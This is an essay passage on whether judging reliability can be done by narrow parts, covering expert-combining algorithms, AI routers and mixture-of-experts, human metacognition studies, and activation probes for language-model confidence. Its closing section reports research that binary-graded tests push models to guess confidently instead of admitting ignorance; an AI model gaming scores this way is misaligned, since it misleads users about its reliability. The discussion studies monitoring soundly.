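Using a general learner to train the specialised parts is of limited help to builders, because how a part was made doesn't determine what information it can use when it runs. If a general learner trained an excellent fever monitor and then left it alone, the monitor would still not take account of a recall notice issued the next week. The learner would have to keep running and detect that the monitor had become unreliable, which is itself a monitoring task. The essay tentatively proposes that people have some general machinery above their narrow skills, for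 planning, learning and "other cognitive skills that are useful in metacognition". If that is right, an ensemble avoids the argument's conclusion only by including a part that isn't narrow.

### A vote among experts

Whether a collection of specialists is better than its best member depends on how well they combine. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong illustrates this by imagining that a system's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored up to 100. Suppose that systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the social specialist is the most powerful. Joining it perfectly to a spatial specialist would give (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. But if the two communicate so badly that the pair scores only (21, 21, 5), its power is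 2,205, less than either had alone.

The commenter who said the problem of combining experts was already solved meant the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1989. Suppose eight experts each predict every day whether it will rain.

1. Give each expert a weight of 1.
2. Each day, add up the weights on each side and go with the heavier side.
3. When the weather is known, halve the weight of every expert who was wrong.

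This guarantees that the combined forecast will not do much worse than the best expert, whoever that turns out to be. With n experts, the total weight starts at n. Whenever the combined forecast is wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, and that half or more is cut in two, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M such mistakes it is at most n × (¾)^M. An expert who has made m mistakes still has a weight of (½)^m, which can't be more than the total. So (½)^m ≤ n × (¾)^M, and taking logarithms gives

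M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

If the best of the eight experts makes 10 mistakes, the combination makes at most 31 (2.41 × 13, rounded down). This bound does not depend on how long the experts take to make those mistakes, and doubling the number of experts raises it by only two or three mistakes.

The commenter calls this method "minimax optimal", meaning that no other has a better worst-case guarantee. This slightly overstates its performance. If two experts always disagree and an opponent picks the weather, any fixed rule can be wrong every day while one of the experts is right at least half the time. So no fixed rule can have a guarantee below twice the best expert's mistakes, and the guarantee for this one is about 2.41 times as many. Following one expert at random, with probability proportional to the weights, lowers the bound in the example to an average of about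 18 mistakes, provided the weather doesn't depend on which expert is drawn.

The algorithm learns which experts to rely on without any knowledge of meteorology. It is a narrow component that monitors other components, and its guarantee holds even if all of them are bad, although it then ensures very little.

### Experts who may abstain

Specialists cannot usefully answer most questions, and the simplest way for them to signal this is to abstain. In 1997, Yoav Freund and three colleagues analysed experts that can abstain.

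Only experts who answer can vote. Afterwards the algorithm halves the weights of those who were wrong, as before, then scales up the weights of everyone who voted until they add up to their total before the vote. Anyone who abstained keeps the same weight. Suppose three experts with a weight of 1 each answer and two are wrong. Halving leaves ½, ½ and 1, which add up to 2, so the algorithm multiplies each by 1.5 to restore the total of 3. The two who were wrong now have 0.75 each and the one who was right has 1.5.

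The total for all n experts never changes, so no single weight can exceed n. Each time the combined answer is wrong, the scaling multiplies every voter's weight by at least 4/3. Take any expert i who has been wrong m_i times, and let M_i be the number of times the combined answer was wrong on the questions that i answered. Then (½)^(m_i) × (4/3)^(M_i) ≤ n, which gives the same bound as before:

M_i ≤ 2.41 × (m_i + log₂ n)

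If a fever specialist answers only questions about fever and is rarely wrong, the whole system will rarely be wrong about fever. The same applies to a tax specialist, or any other expert in the system, that is just as reliable in its own field. So a narrow rule can combine narrow experts into a system with a wider range than any of them, which is what the argument's critics want to show.

But each expert has to detect when it should abstain, and this requires some self-monitoring. If only one expert answers, it wins the vote however low its weight has fallen. The fever detector with the recalled thermometer would not abstain, because a high reading on a child is the sort of case it was built for.

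### Planning a voyage

Armstrong replied that a social bot and a stock-market predictor would still need an interface, and asked how anyone would automate building one. The commenter thought this was only a practical problem, since one can in principle turn every prediction problem into predicting a sequence of ones and zeros. Armstrong doubted that people learn to deal with one another that way, and the commenter replied that they do "in principle".

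Experts that all write their outputs in ones and zeros share a format, but they can vote only if they are also answering the same question. In the thread's example of planning an expedition like Columbus's, a courtier predicts how much more money another month at court will bring, a shipwright estimates the chance that a hull will leak, and an officer judges how the crew will behave after eight weeks without seeing land. These predictions don't compete, so a vote can't combine them. The planner has to work out how they affect one another. A leak matters more on a longer route, more money could pay for a second ship, and a month at court may mean sailing in worse weather.

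She could make them all answer one question, such as whether to sail in August, but then their confidences would have to be comparable. The shipwright's 70% may be based on hundreds of hulls and the courtier's on a few conversations with the treasurer. The algorithm could learn to discount the courtier, but only from a long record of whether his predictions came true.

A voyage doesn't provide that series. Columbus was away for about seven months, and if a ship sinks, nobody may learn whose advice was wrong. Success can also be misleading. Experts who advised the Spanish crown thought Asia was much further away than Columbus claimed, and they were right. He found land because two continents unknown to both sides were in the way. If the question had been whether he would find land, the algorithm would have halved the weights of the advisers whose geography was better.

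A planner can handle this if she understands why each prediction succeeded or failed, but that takes knowledge of geography as well as the advisers' records. Weighted majority works best for problems that come up thousands of times and have a clear answer soon afterwards, such as whether a message is spam. A single large decision across several subjects needs another way to combine the predictions.

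### Where to put the monitoring

In a system made of parts, a designer can put the monitoring in several places, and each needs different information.

If every part monitors itself, each one needs a way to detect inputs outside what it was trained for. It can compare a new input with its training examples and report low confidence when the input is very different from them. The parts also have to report confidence on the same scale, so that whatever combines them can compare a fever detector's 70% with a search engine's. But a part can't detect that an ordinary-looking input is wrong if the reason lies outside its own area.

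A router is a component that decides which part should handle each task. It needs a record of how well each part has done on different kinds of task, and a way to recognise which kind a new task is. It usually chooses before any part has produced an answer, so its choice depends on the question and not on the part's reasoning. It can learn that one medical program is poor with infants. But to stop using the fever detector because of a factory notice, it would have to understand the notice, which a narrow component could not do.

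The designer could instead let a general model call narrow tools and decide how much to trust their results. The model would need to know roughly how each tool works, what might have gone wrong with it, and anything else relevant to the case. For example, if it has read the recall notice, it can discount the thermometer's reading. The tools stay simple and easy to test, but the general model needs wide access to what the system knows, in line with the argument that such access is necessary. There is also a risk that a systematic error in the model's reasoning can affect both the answer and the check.

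A person can supply information that no part of the system has, such as the brother's confession, but only if she sees the evidence as well as the conclusion and has enough time to think about it. Someone who has to approve a thousand answers an hour will approve most of them unread, so a system that relies on her still needs a faster monitor to choose which ones she should review.

An independent part can be useful even if it contains very little knowledge. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence*, an opinion piece in favour of modular AI, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. Earlier models had separate electromechanical switches that could block a dangerous dose even if the software had a bug. The designers of the Therac-25 removed these switches and relied on software both to control the beam and to run the safety checks. When the software failed,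 nothing else stopped the beam, and several patients received massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

The same piece proposes an executive that uses Bayes' theorem to combine reports from specialised modules. It argues that the executive would not need to be intelligent because it would be "a statistical mechanism". But the executive would have to work out figures like the 40% chance of a faulty thermometer by itself, for every module and every unusual circumstance, and according to the argument, no narrow part can do this.

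### Composite systems in 2025 and 2026

Two narrow parts can achieve something together that neither could alone. AlphaGeometry2, which Google DeepMind described in February 2025, pairs a language model trained for geometry with a program that derives consequences by strict rules. The model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and the program works out whether they lead to a proof. The pair solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, slightly more than the average gold medallist. The model doesn't need to judge how good its suggestions are, because a bad one fails to produce a proof, but most subjects have no such test.

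GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, put some of the monitoring in a router. According to OpenAI's documentation, the router chooses between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones, based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router partly on which answers users preferred, when they switched models and whether answers were correct. The router could therefore learn from feedback on a huge number of similar decisions, which the planner of a voyage can't do. But both models had very broad knowledge, so the router's success is little evidence of whether narrow models can be combined this way.

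Systems that divide work among several agents have the same limitation as evidence. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans a search, gives parts of it to subagents that work in parallel, and combines what they find. On the company's own test it did 90% better than a single agent, but it used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic reported that such designs suit work that splits into independent pieces and do badly when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, much as Ngo had predicted. In Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, the coordinating agent learned by trial and error how to divide a task among as many as 100 subagents. In both systems the subagents are general language models with narrow assignments.

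Kimi K2.5 is also a "mixture of experts", a design that many recent models share. The experts are blocks of the network inside a layer. For each token, a small router scores the experts in that layer, sends the token's vector to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs. Kimi K2.5 has 384 experts in each such layer and uses eight of them per token, along with one that is always active, so it can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. The design is easy to mistake for a team of specialists. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* describes it as an attempt to build many specialised experts inside one model, and Drexler cited a 2017 translation system of this kind as evidence that AI systems divide labour spontaneously.

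Experts do specialise, but often not by subject. In Drexler's example, they divided up peculiar features of grammar and meaning. When the AI company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious division of experts between subjects such as biology and philosophy, although the choice of expert sometimes followed the form of the text, such as indentation in code.

An expert resembles Fodor's modules in that it can use only the vector it receives and its own stored numbers. But that vector isn't restricted to one kind of information. Earlier layers have mixed in material from anywhere in the context, so an expert processing the word "fever" may receive traces of a recall notice from twenty pages earlier. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, the visual system can't use the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal. The experts are also trained together with the rest of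 the model, rather than built separately and then joined.

The router inside a mixture of experts isn't a monitor either. Its scores weight the experts' outputs much as weighted majority weights votes, but it computes them from the current token, not from a record of which experts were right. It is trained to help the model predict text and, usually, to spread work evenly among the experts. A high score means that the expert suits this token, and the model can route every token well while stating something false.

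## What studies of people show about how self-monitoring is organised

People can judge their own reliability at least some of the time, so the human mind is a working example of what the builders of a general AI want. If self-monitoring is a separate part of that mind, the case for building it separately in an AI is stronger. But self-monitoring could also be several parts, perhaps one for sight and another for memory, or people could do it with some other capacity, such as the one they use to work out what others are thinking.

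### Measuring insight

In a typical experiment, two circles of dots flash on a screen. The participant says which circle held more dots and then rates her confidence. Her average confidence shows whether she tends to overrate or underrate herself. Her resolution, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Raw resolution isn't a fair measure of insight because it depends on how hard the task is. On an easy task, the evidence is strong on most trials and weak on the few that people get wrong, so almost anyone can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On a hard task, the evidence is weak throughout, so this is more difficult. On a visual task, someone with excellent insight may therefore score worse than someone with poor insight but much better eyesight.

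Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed a correction for this, based on the statistics of telling signals from noise. It starts from skill at the task itself:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the proportion of "left" answers when the left circle has more dots, and false alarms are the proportion of "left" answers when the right circle has more. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. With 80% hits and 20% false alarms, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

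Meta-d′ is calculated from a participant's confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal rater, whose confidence makes full use of the evidence behind her answers, would need for her ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as the participant's do. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is the participant's metacognitive efficiency. A participant with a d′ of 1.68 and a meta-d′ of 0.84 has an efficiency of 0.5. A value of 1 means that the participant's confidence is as informative as the evidence allows.

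The correction isn't perfect. Fleming (2023) notes in *Metacognition and Confidence*, a review of the field, that several researchers have challenged the assumption that efficiency is fully independent of skill and of average confidence. But the correction lets researchers ask whether people with good insight into what they see also have good insight into what they remember.

### Does insight carry over from one task to another?

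Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults in Grenoble four tasks of 40 trials each. One was the dots task. In another, participants had to remember which of two words they had earlier seen paired with a third. They also answered general knowledge questions, such as which painter is the main representative of Cubism. In the remaining task, they saw a string like 7A5N2 for a second and had to add up the numbers while remembering the letters (the answer would be 14AN).

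Efficiency in one task correlated with efficiency in another, with coefficients between 0.28 and 0.69. Squaring these shows that pairs of tasks shared between 8% and 48% of their variation. Five of the six correlations were reliably above zero. Some of them linked tasks where skill at one did not predict skill at the other, so general ability is an unlikely explanation.

The highest correlation, though, was between dots and general knowledge, while the two memory tasks correlated at 0.41. If monitoring had one part for memory and another for sight, the two memory tasks should have had the highest correlation. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the ability to judge a question's difficulty carries over between tasks. People can easily see that 50 dots against 52 is a close call, and most know that an obscure actor is harder to name than a famous one. Word pairs give fewer clues to their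 difficulty.

These figures also depend on the statistical method. Forty trials are too few to measure one person's efficiency well, so the researchers used a model that estimates everyone's efficiency at once and uses the group's data to inform each estimate. They chose this model after collecting the data. When they estimated each person separately, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, and only two of the six were significant. Their simulations suggest that the group model is more accurate with so few trials.

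Earlier results were mixed. Across 19 experiments, the average correlation was 0.55 between different perceptual tasks but only 0.09 between perception and memory, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Newer work points to a modest overlap. Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) planned their analysis in advance, controlled for skill, and found up to 15–20% shared variation across perception, memory and knowledge (*Domain generality in metacognitive ability*). *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, which covers ten tasks and between 253 and 547 people in Denmark and Poland, reports weak generality, with one "metacognitive module" for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. By contrast, *Intention offloading* reports that efficiency carried over between two perceptual tasks but not to memory.

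Here "module" refers to a pattern in the correlations, which can't show how many parts produced it. A person's two eyes tend to be about equally good, although they are separate organs, because the same genes and habits shaped both. Two separate monitors could be equally good for similar reasons. A single monitor could also do well on one task and badly on another, if the first task provided better clues.

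Lund and colleagues asked trivia questions about nutrition and about the world economy, matched in difficulty and format. Insight carried over less between these two sets than between any other pair of tasks, although it should have carried over most. Lund and colleagues think people may start with different beliefs about how good they are at each subject. For example, a keen cook may know that she can trust her hunches about vitamins but have no idea whether to trust her hunches about exports.

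### Damage and stimulation

Brain damage can show whether monitoring is separable from the task it monitors. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) compared seven patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, with 11 patients who had temporal lobe damage and 19 people with no brain damage. Each person did 200 trials of the dots task and 200 of a memory task in which they chose which of two words had been on a list. A program kept adjusting the dots so that everyone got about 65% right.

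| Group | People | Efficiency for dots | Efficiency for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 7 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 11 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No damage | 19 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were as accurate as everyone else on both tasks and no less confident on average. But their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right about the dots, though it was as good a guide as other people's for the words. This is hard to explain if the damage broke a single monitor that covers everything.

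With only seven patients, though, the result needs support from other evidence. Fleming and colleagues also note a general weakness of such findings, which is that if dots are harder to monitor than words, partial damage to one shared monitor could impair monitoring of dots but not of words. They think this unlikely because the two tasks made similar demands, but ruling it out would require patients with the opposite problem, who monitor words poorly and dots normally. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) found that monkeys need another part of the prefrontal cortex to monitor their memories, so the prefrontal cortex does not monitor only perception.

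Magnetic stimulation can disturb a healthy brain for a few minutes. In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues applied rapid magnetic pulses to both sides of the upper prefrontal cortex in 20 people, who then tried to tell a square from a diamond. Accuracy stayed at about 75% by design, but meta-d′ fell. For years this was some of the best evidence that a specific region monitors perception.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried twice to repeat Rounis's result and failed. In the first experiment, they recruited 90 people, kept 53 for analysis and found no effect at any site compared with stimulation at the top of the head. In the second, they kept 17 of 27. After prefrontal stimulation, three got clearly worse at monitoring, four got clearly better and ten showed no clear change. The combined results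 were about three times as probable if the stimulation did nothing as if it had the effect Rounis reported.

The two teams disagree about which participants to count. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone who used one answer or one confidence rating almost all the time, because z approaches infinity as a proportion nears 0 or 1, which makes meta-d′ unstable. This rule would have excluded 13 of Rounis's 20 participants. When Bor and colleagues included the people they had excluded, they too found a significant effect, but it came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline in the stimulated group.

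Members of the original team criticised the replication, and Bor's group replied in *Response to Ruby et al*. Bor and colleagues also allow that medically safe pulses may be too weak to disturb monitoring, in which case little could be learned about the region from their failure to find an effect. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* reports a causal role for the lateral prefrontal cortex, but Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, call the stimulation evidence inconsistent overall. The evidence from rats is better. Fleming's review describes cells in a frontal region of the rat brain whose activity tracks how likely the rat's last choice was to be right, whether it chose by sound or by smell. When researchers switched that region off, the rats chose as accurately as before, but how long they waited for a reward no longer depended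 on how likely they were to get it.

So monitoring seems at least partly separable from the task, and it may be both general and task-specific. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned people while they judged their own perceptions and memories. They found some patterns of activity common to both kinds of judgement and others specific to each. Fleming also describes recordings from surgical patients in which a single population of cells signalled errors in a way common to two tasks and also carried information about which task the patient was doing.

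### An arbitrator between habit and planning

The experiments so far concern confidence in single answers, but the brain may also monitor the methods it uses to make choices. A commuter can drive to work by habit, repeating whatever has worked before, or plan a route using her knowledge of which road leads where. Habit is quick and usually good enough, but some process has to determine when to plan instead.

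Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty studied how the brain chooses between habit and planning in 2014 by scanning 22 people who made pairs of choices to collect coloured tokens worth money. Sometimes only one colour paid, and sometimes it was hard to predict where a choice would lead. In the model they fitted to the results, the habit system makes errors in predicting the size of rewards, and the planning system makes errors in predicting where choices lead. An arbitrator judges each system's reliability by the size of its recent errors and gives more control to the more reliable one. Activity in two prefrontal areas varied with the reliability of each system and with the comparison between them.

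If the model is right, people have the kind of monitor that critics of premise 3 describe. The arbitrator needs only a running record of errors, not any knowledge of roads or tokens. Brain scans can't show that the two areas do the arbitrating, but the model explains people's choices well.

Like the engineers' monitors, an arbitrator that used only past surprises could not respond to news. If the commuter heard on the radio that a bridge on her route had closed, she would still follow her usual route out of habit until she reached the barrier. Most people who hear such news take another route, so either the human arbitrator uses more than past surprises or something else can overrule it.

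### One body of evidence or two

Fleming and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw asked in 2017 what confidence is made from. On the simpler picture, which they call first-order, a single body of evidence X produces both the answer and the confidence:

confidence = P(answer is right | X)

When choosing between two options, such a person can never think that she is probably wrong, because if X favoured the other option, she would have picked it. But people often press the wrong key and realise at once. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a brain response about a tenth of a second after the slip, before any feedback.

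On the second-order picture, confidence comes from evidence of its own, which overlaps with the evidence behind the answer, and from the fact that one gave that answer:

confidence = P(answer is right | X_conf, answer)

Suppose a hurried participant gets 70% of her answers right. Just afterwards, a second look at the fading image favours the correct circle 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the second look agrees with her answer, the probability that she was right is

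(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

If it disagrees, the probability is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

so she now thinks she was probably wrong. The more the errors of the two looks overlap, the less the second can reveal, and if they are identical the second-order picture turns into the first.

Several findings fit the view that a second system judges confidence. Fleming's review reports that people's confidence usually distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better when they rate it after answering than before. Disturbing the brain's preparation for movement makes confidence less accurate, as if people learn something from their own action. But evidence that keeps arriving after the answer could explain some of this without a second system. Fleming concludes that people can base confidence directly on the evidence in simple cases but need a further stage in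 others.

If confidence is first-order, there is no separate monitor to build or damage. This resembles the Bayesian objection to premise 2, that a good probability already includes the self-assessment. Second-order confidence allows a separate monitor, but the monitor needs an estimate of how reliable the first process is. In the example, it needed the 70%, the 80% and how far the errors overlap. A narrow component could learn these numbers from experience for dots on a screen. But 70% is wrong at four in the morning without glasses, and the component would need some way to detect that. People get such numbers wrong even in the laboratory. For example, they underestimate how blurred their peripheral vision is, and so are too confident about what they see there.

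### Feelings, mindreading and lessons

The philosopher Joëlle Proust distinguishes two kinds of metacognition. Analytic metacognition is explicit thought about one's own mind, and requires concepts such as belief or memory. Procedural metacognition uses feelings to guide thinking without such concepts, as when someone senses that a name is on the tip of their tongue. Animals and babies appear to have procedural metacognition. For example, monkeys that can skip a hard trial for a small, certain reward tend to skip the trials they would have got wrong.

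Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, extends this to reasoning. He uses Paul Boghossian's example of a highly strung man who thinks "I'm having so much fun" and always finds himself concluding that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but it doesn't seem to him that the second follows. Shea thinks the man lacks a feeling of reliability, which roughly tracks how trustworthy that type of step has been. This feeling saves a thinker from stopping to check every step. It also avoids a regress in which she needs a further belief that each step is sound, and then another about that belief.

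A feeling like this could come from a narrow component, and Shea calls it a relatively crude signal. People can have it about an invalid argument and lack it at a valid step in a proof. One of its functions is to make a person stop, reflect or look for more information when something seems off, and that closer look may still draw on anything the person knows.

Carruthers denies that people have a special faculty for knowing their own minds. He thinks metacognition is mindreading turned on oneself, so people work out what they think and how sure they are from clues, much as they work out what a friend thinks from her face and behaviour. He also doubts that the monkeys are monitoring themselves. An animal that skips a trial because the dots are ambiguous needs only to judge the dots, and Fleming agrees that this type of test can't show whether the animal is monitoring itself.

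The best evidence for Carruthers's view is a set of experiments by Nicholson and colleagues in 2021, which Fleming summarises. People who were better at reading others' minds also had better insight when they rated their confidence, and autistic participants had less insight than others. Doing a mindreading task at the same time interfered with confidence ratings, while an equally demanding task of another kind did not. But when participants showed their confidence by gambling on their answers instead of rating it, the link with mindreading disappeared. Perhaps the feelings Proust describes are enough for gambling, while rating confidence requires something more like the self-interpretation Carruthers describes.

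Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, report evidence against Carruthers. People who judged how well they had learned something used brain areas involved in memory retrieval, while people who judged someone else's learning used areas involved in understanding intentions. Carruthers could reply that people have different clues about themselves than about others, so he would expect some difference even if the same process interprets both. Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, pooled 47 imaging studies and found some overlap between metacognition and mindreading in the middle of the prefrontal cortex.

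Carruthers's view matters to the argument because mindreading can require many kinds of knowledge. To work out whether a friend is late because she forgot, you might need to know about her job, last week's quarrel or a train strike. If people judge their own reliability in the same way, premise 3 looks more plausible. Carruthers does count mindreading as a module, but only in a weak sense that allows a module to use some information from outside itself.

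Cecilia Heyes and colleagues argue that people learn much of their metacognition from one another. For example, adults warn children that an answer that comes easily may still be wrong, and tell them to slow down. This could explain why average confidence and insight differ between cultures. Metacognition could still have its own part of the brain, even if much of it is learned. Reading is a recent invention that has to be taught, yet a stroke can take away someone's ability to read while leaving her able to speak and write. The theory does suggest that people can learn rules for when to trust themselves from anyone, and that these rules can be about anything.

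### What a dissociation shows

A patient who judges dots well but has lost insight into her judgements shows that monitoring depends on something the judgements don't. That makes monitoring a module in the loose sense. It doesn't show that monitoring is encapsulated, which is what mattered to Fodor, because encapsulation is about which information a component can use, and damage alone doesn't reveal that. Similarly, if a newspaper still came out during a fact-checkers' strike but had more mistakes, we could conclude that checking is separate from writing, but not whether the checkers normally use a single reference book or a whole library.

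A better test of encapsulation is to give people information from outside the task and see whether their confidence changes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, nothing the viewer learns makes the lines look equal. But when Van Marcke and colleagues gave people false reports of how their scores compared with other participants' scores, their confidence changed while their accuracy and speed did not. Other people's scores aren't part of the evidence on the screen, so the process that produces confidence must use some information beyond that evidence. A narrow monitor could still do this if it had one extra input for how well the person is doing compared with others. The reports also changed only how confident people were overall, which isn't the same as helping them pick out their mistakes.

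Irrelevant information also affects people's confidence. People are more confident that they will remember a word printed in large type, though they don't remember it any better. When a disgusted face is flashed too briefly for people to notice, it changes their heart rate and their confidence in their judgments about moving dots. But a process that is affected by type size may still be unable to use relevant information, such as a product recall.

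Almost none of these experiments has people do what premise 1 describes. Participants choose between two options using evidence on a screen or in a list they have just read, and little else they know could bear on the answer. Researchers design the tasks this way because they need hundreds of comparable trials to calculate meta-d′, but the design leaves out the cases on which the argument depends. Trivia questions come closest to those cases because they draw on a lifetime of reading, and insight carried over least there.

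An experimenter could test the harder cases by telling participants, after a block of trials, that the right-hand side of the screen had been faulty all morning, and seeing who then doubts the answers that relied on it. The most interesting people to test would be patients like those of Fleming and colleagues, whose metacognitive efficiency on the dot task was only 0.46. If they revised their confidence as sensibly as anyone else, the damage must have removed one source of information about reliability and spared whatever combines that information with everything else.

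## Whether a language model's reliability can be read by a small add-on

Researchers can record every value a language model computes while it answers trivia questions, but they can't record every signal in a human brain. They can train a small monitor on these recordings to judge the reliability of the model's answers on one subject, then test it on another. If monitoring depends on a few simple signals, as critics of premise 3 think, the monitor should work on the second subject too. If monitoring often requires knowledge of the subject, the monitor should do much worse on subjects it wasn't trained on.

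### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to estimate a language model's reliability is to ask it to end each answer with a number from 0 to 100 for how confident it is. This requires no access to the model's workings, but the model generates the number like any other text, and the number may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

Token probabilities are a more direct measure of a model's confidence. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a program can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Open questions are harder, because the model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which are the same answer. Researchers therefore often add a step called P(true), in which the program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true,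 and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence.

A program can also ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of the ten name the same city, the confidence is 80%. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note a similar theory of human confidence, in which certainty comes from how consistently the same answer comes to mind. But agreement can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as repeating a popular myth it has learned.

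The last method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest kind:

1. Give the model thousands of trivia questions. For each, save the vector from one layer at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.
2. Let the model answer, and mark the answers.
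3. Average the vectors for the questions it got right (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false).
4. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, w = μ_true − μ_false.
5. For a new question with vector h, calculate how far it lies along that direction from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for right answers and (2, 6) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, −4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (3.5, 4). A new question at (6, 3) scores (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.3. The score is positive, so the question resembles those the model gets right.

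Real vectors are longer, but the probe is still tiny. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, w has 8,192 numbers, compared with the model's 70 billion. Once the vectors were saved, training the probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Training on as few as 160 questions produced a robust probe, and training on 2,560 produced one as good as training on the full set of 48,540.

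The score isn't a probability, so it has no calibration until someone matches scores with how often past answers with those scores were right. Researchers mostly test its resolution with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless monitor gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

### What the readings are worth

Much of this research follows *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They introduced P(true), and they also trained models to estimate, from a question alone, their chance of answering it correctly. The models did both fairly well. On kinds of question not seen in training, the second estimate still partly separated the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated. The estimate also rose when the prompt included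 a relevant document or a hint for solving a mathematics problem.

Later studies disagree about how much insight models have. Steyvers and Peters attribute part of the disagreement to how confidence is measured, since token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. In one test of GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.778, but it was too high on average. Larger models tend to do better at both separating answers and avoiding overconfidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds no consensus on what "metacognition" means for a language model, and some of the studies it covers use the word for little more than revising a draft.

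Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 recent models 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social understanding. In five of the areas, each model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure was the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39 percentage points, and seven other models exceeded 15. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers in every area, although almost all of them were right.

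Insight also seemed to vary widely between areas. Sonnet's difference was 8 points in the learning tasks but 93 in the executive function tasks, which involved comparing quantities. This is weak evidence for separate monitoring abilities because Sonnet made only two errors on the 88 executive function questions (97.7% accuracy). It evidently withdrew both, along with six of its 86 right answers. Another model, GLM-5, had a difference of 0 points in one area and 59 in another, where it made about five errors. Cacioli also gave each question to each model only once and warns that measurement noise may explain some of the variation.

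### Exams that reward guessing

In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models may express too much confidence because of how people grade them. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements.

In the paper, Kalai and colleagues first explain why we should expect some errors from a language model even before it is trained as an assistant. The model can learn rules such as spelling from millions of examples in its training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no rule. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

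A model could respond "I don't know", but nearly all of the popular tests examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess, like students in an exam with no penalty for errors.

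Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Someone who is 90% sure gains an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points by answering. Someone who is 60% sure loses an average of 0.6 points, and would do better to admit being unsure. At the threshold, the average gain is zero.

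OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, illustrated the point with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Grading that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher. If each error loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

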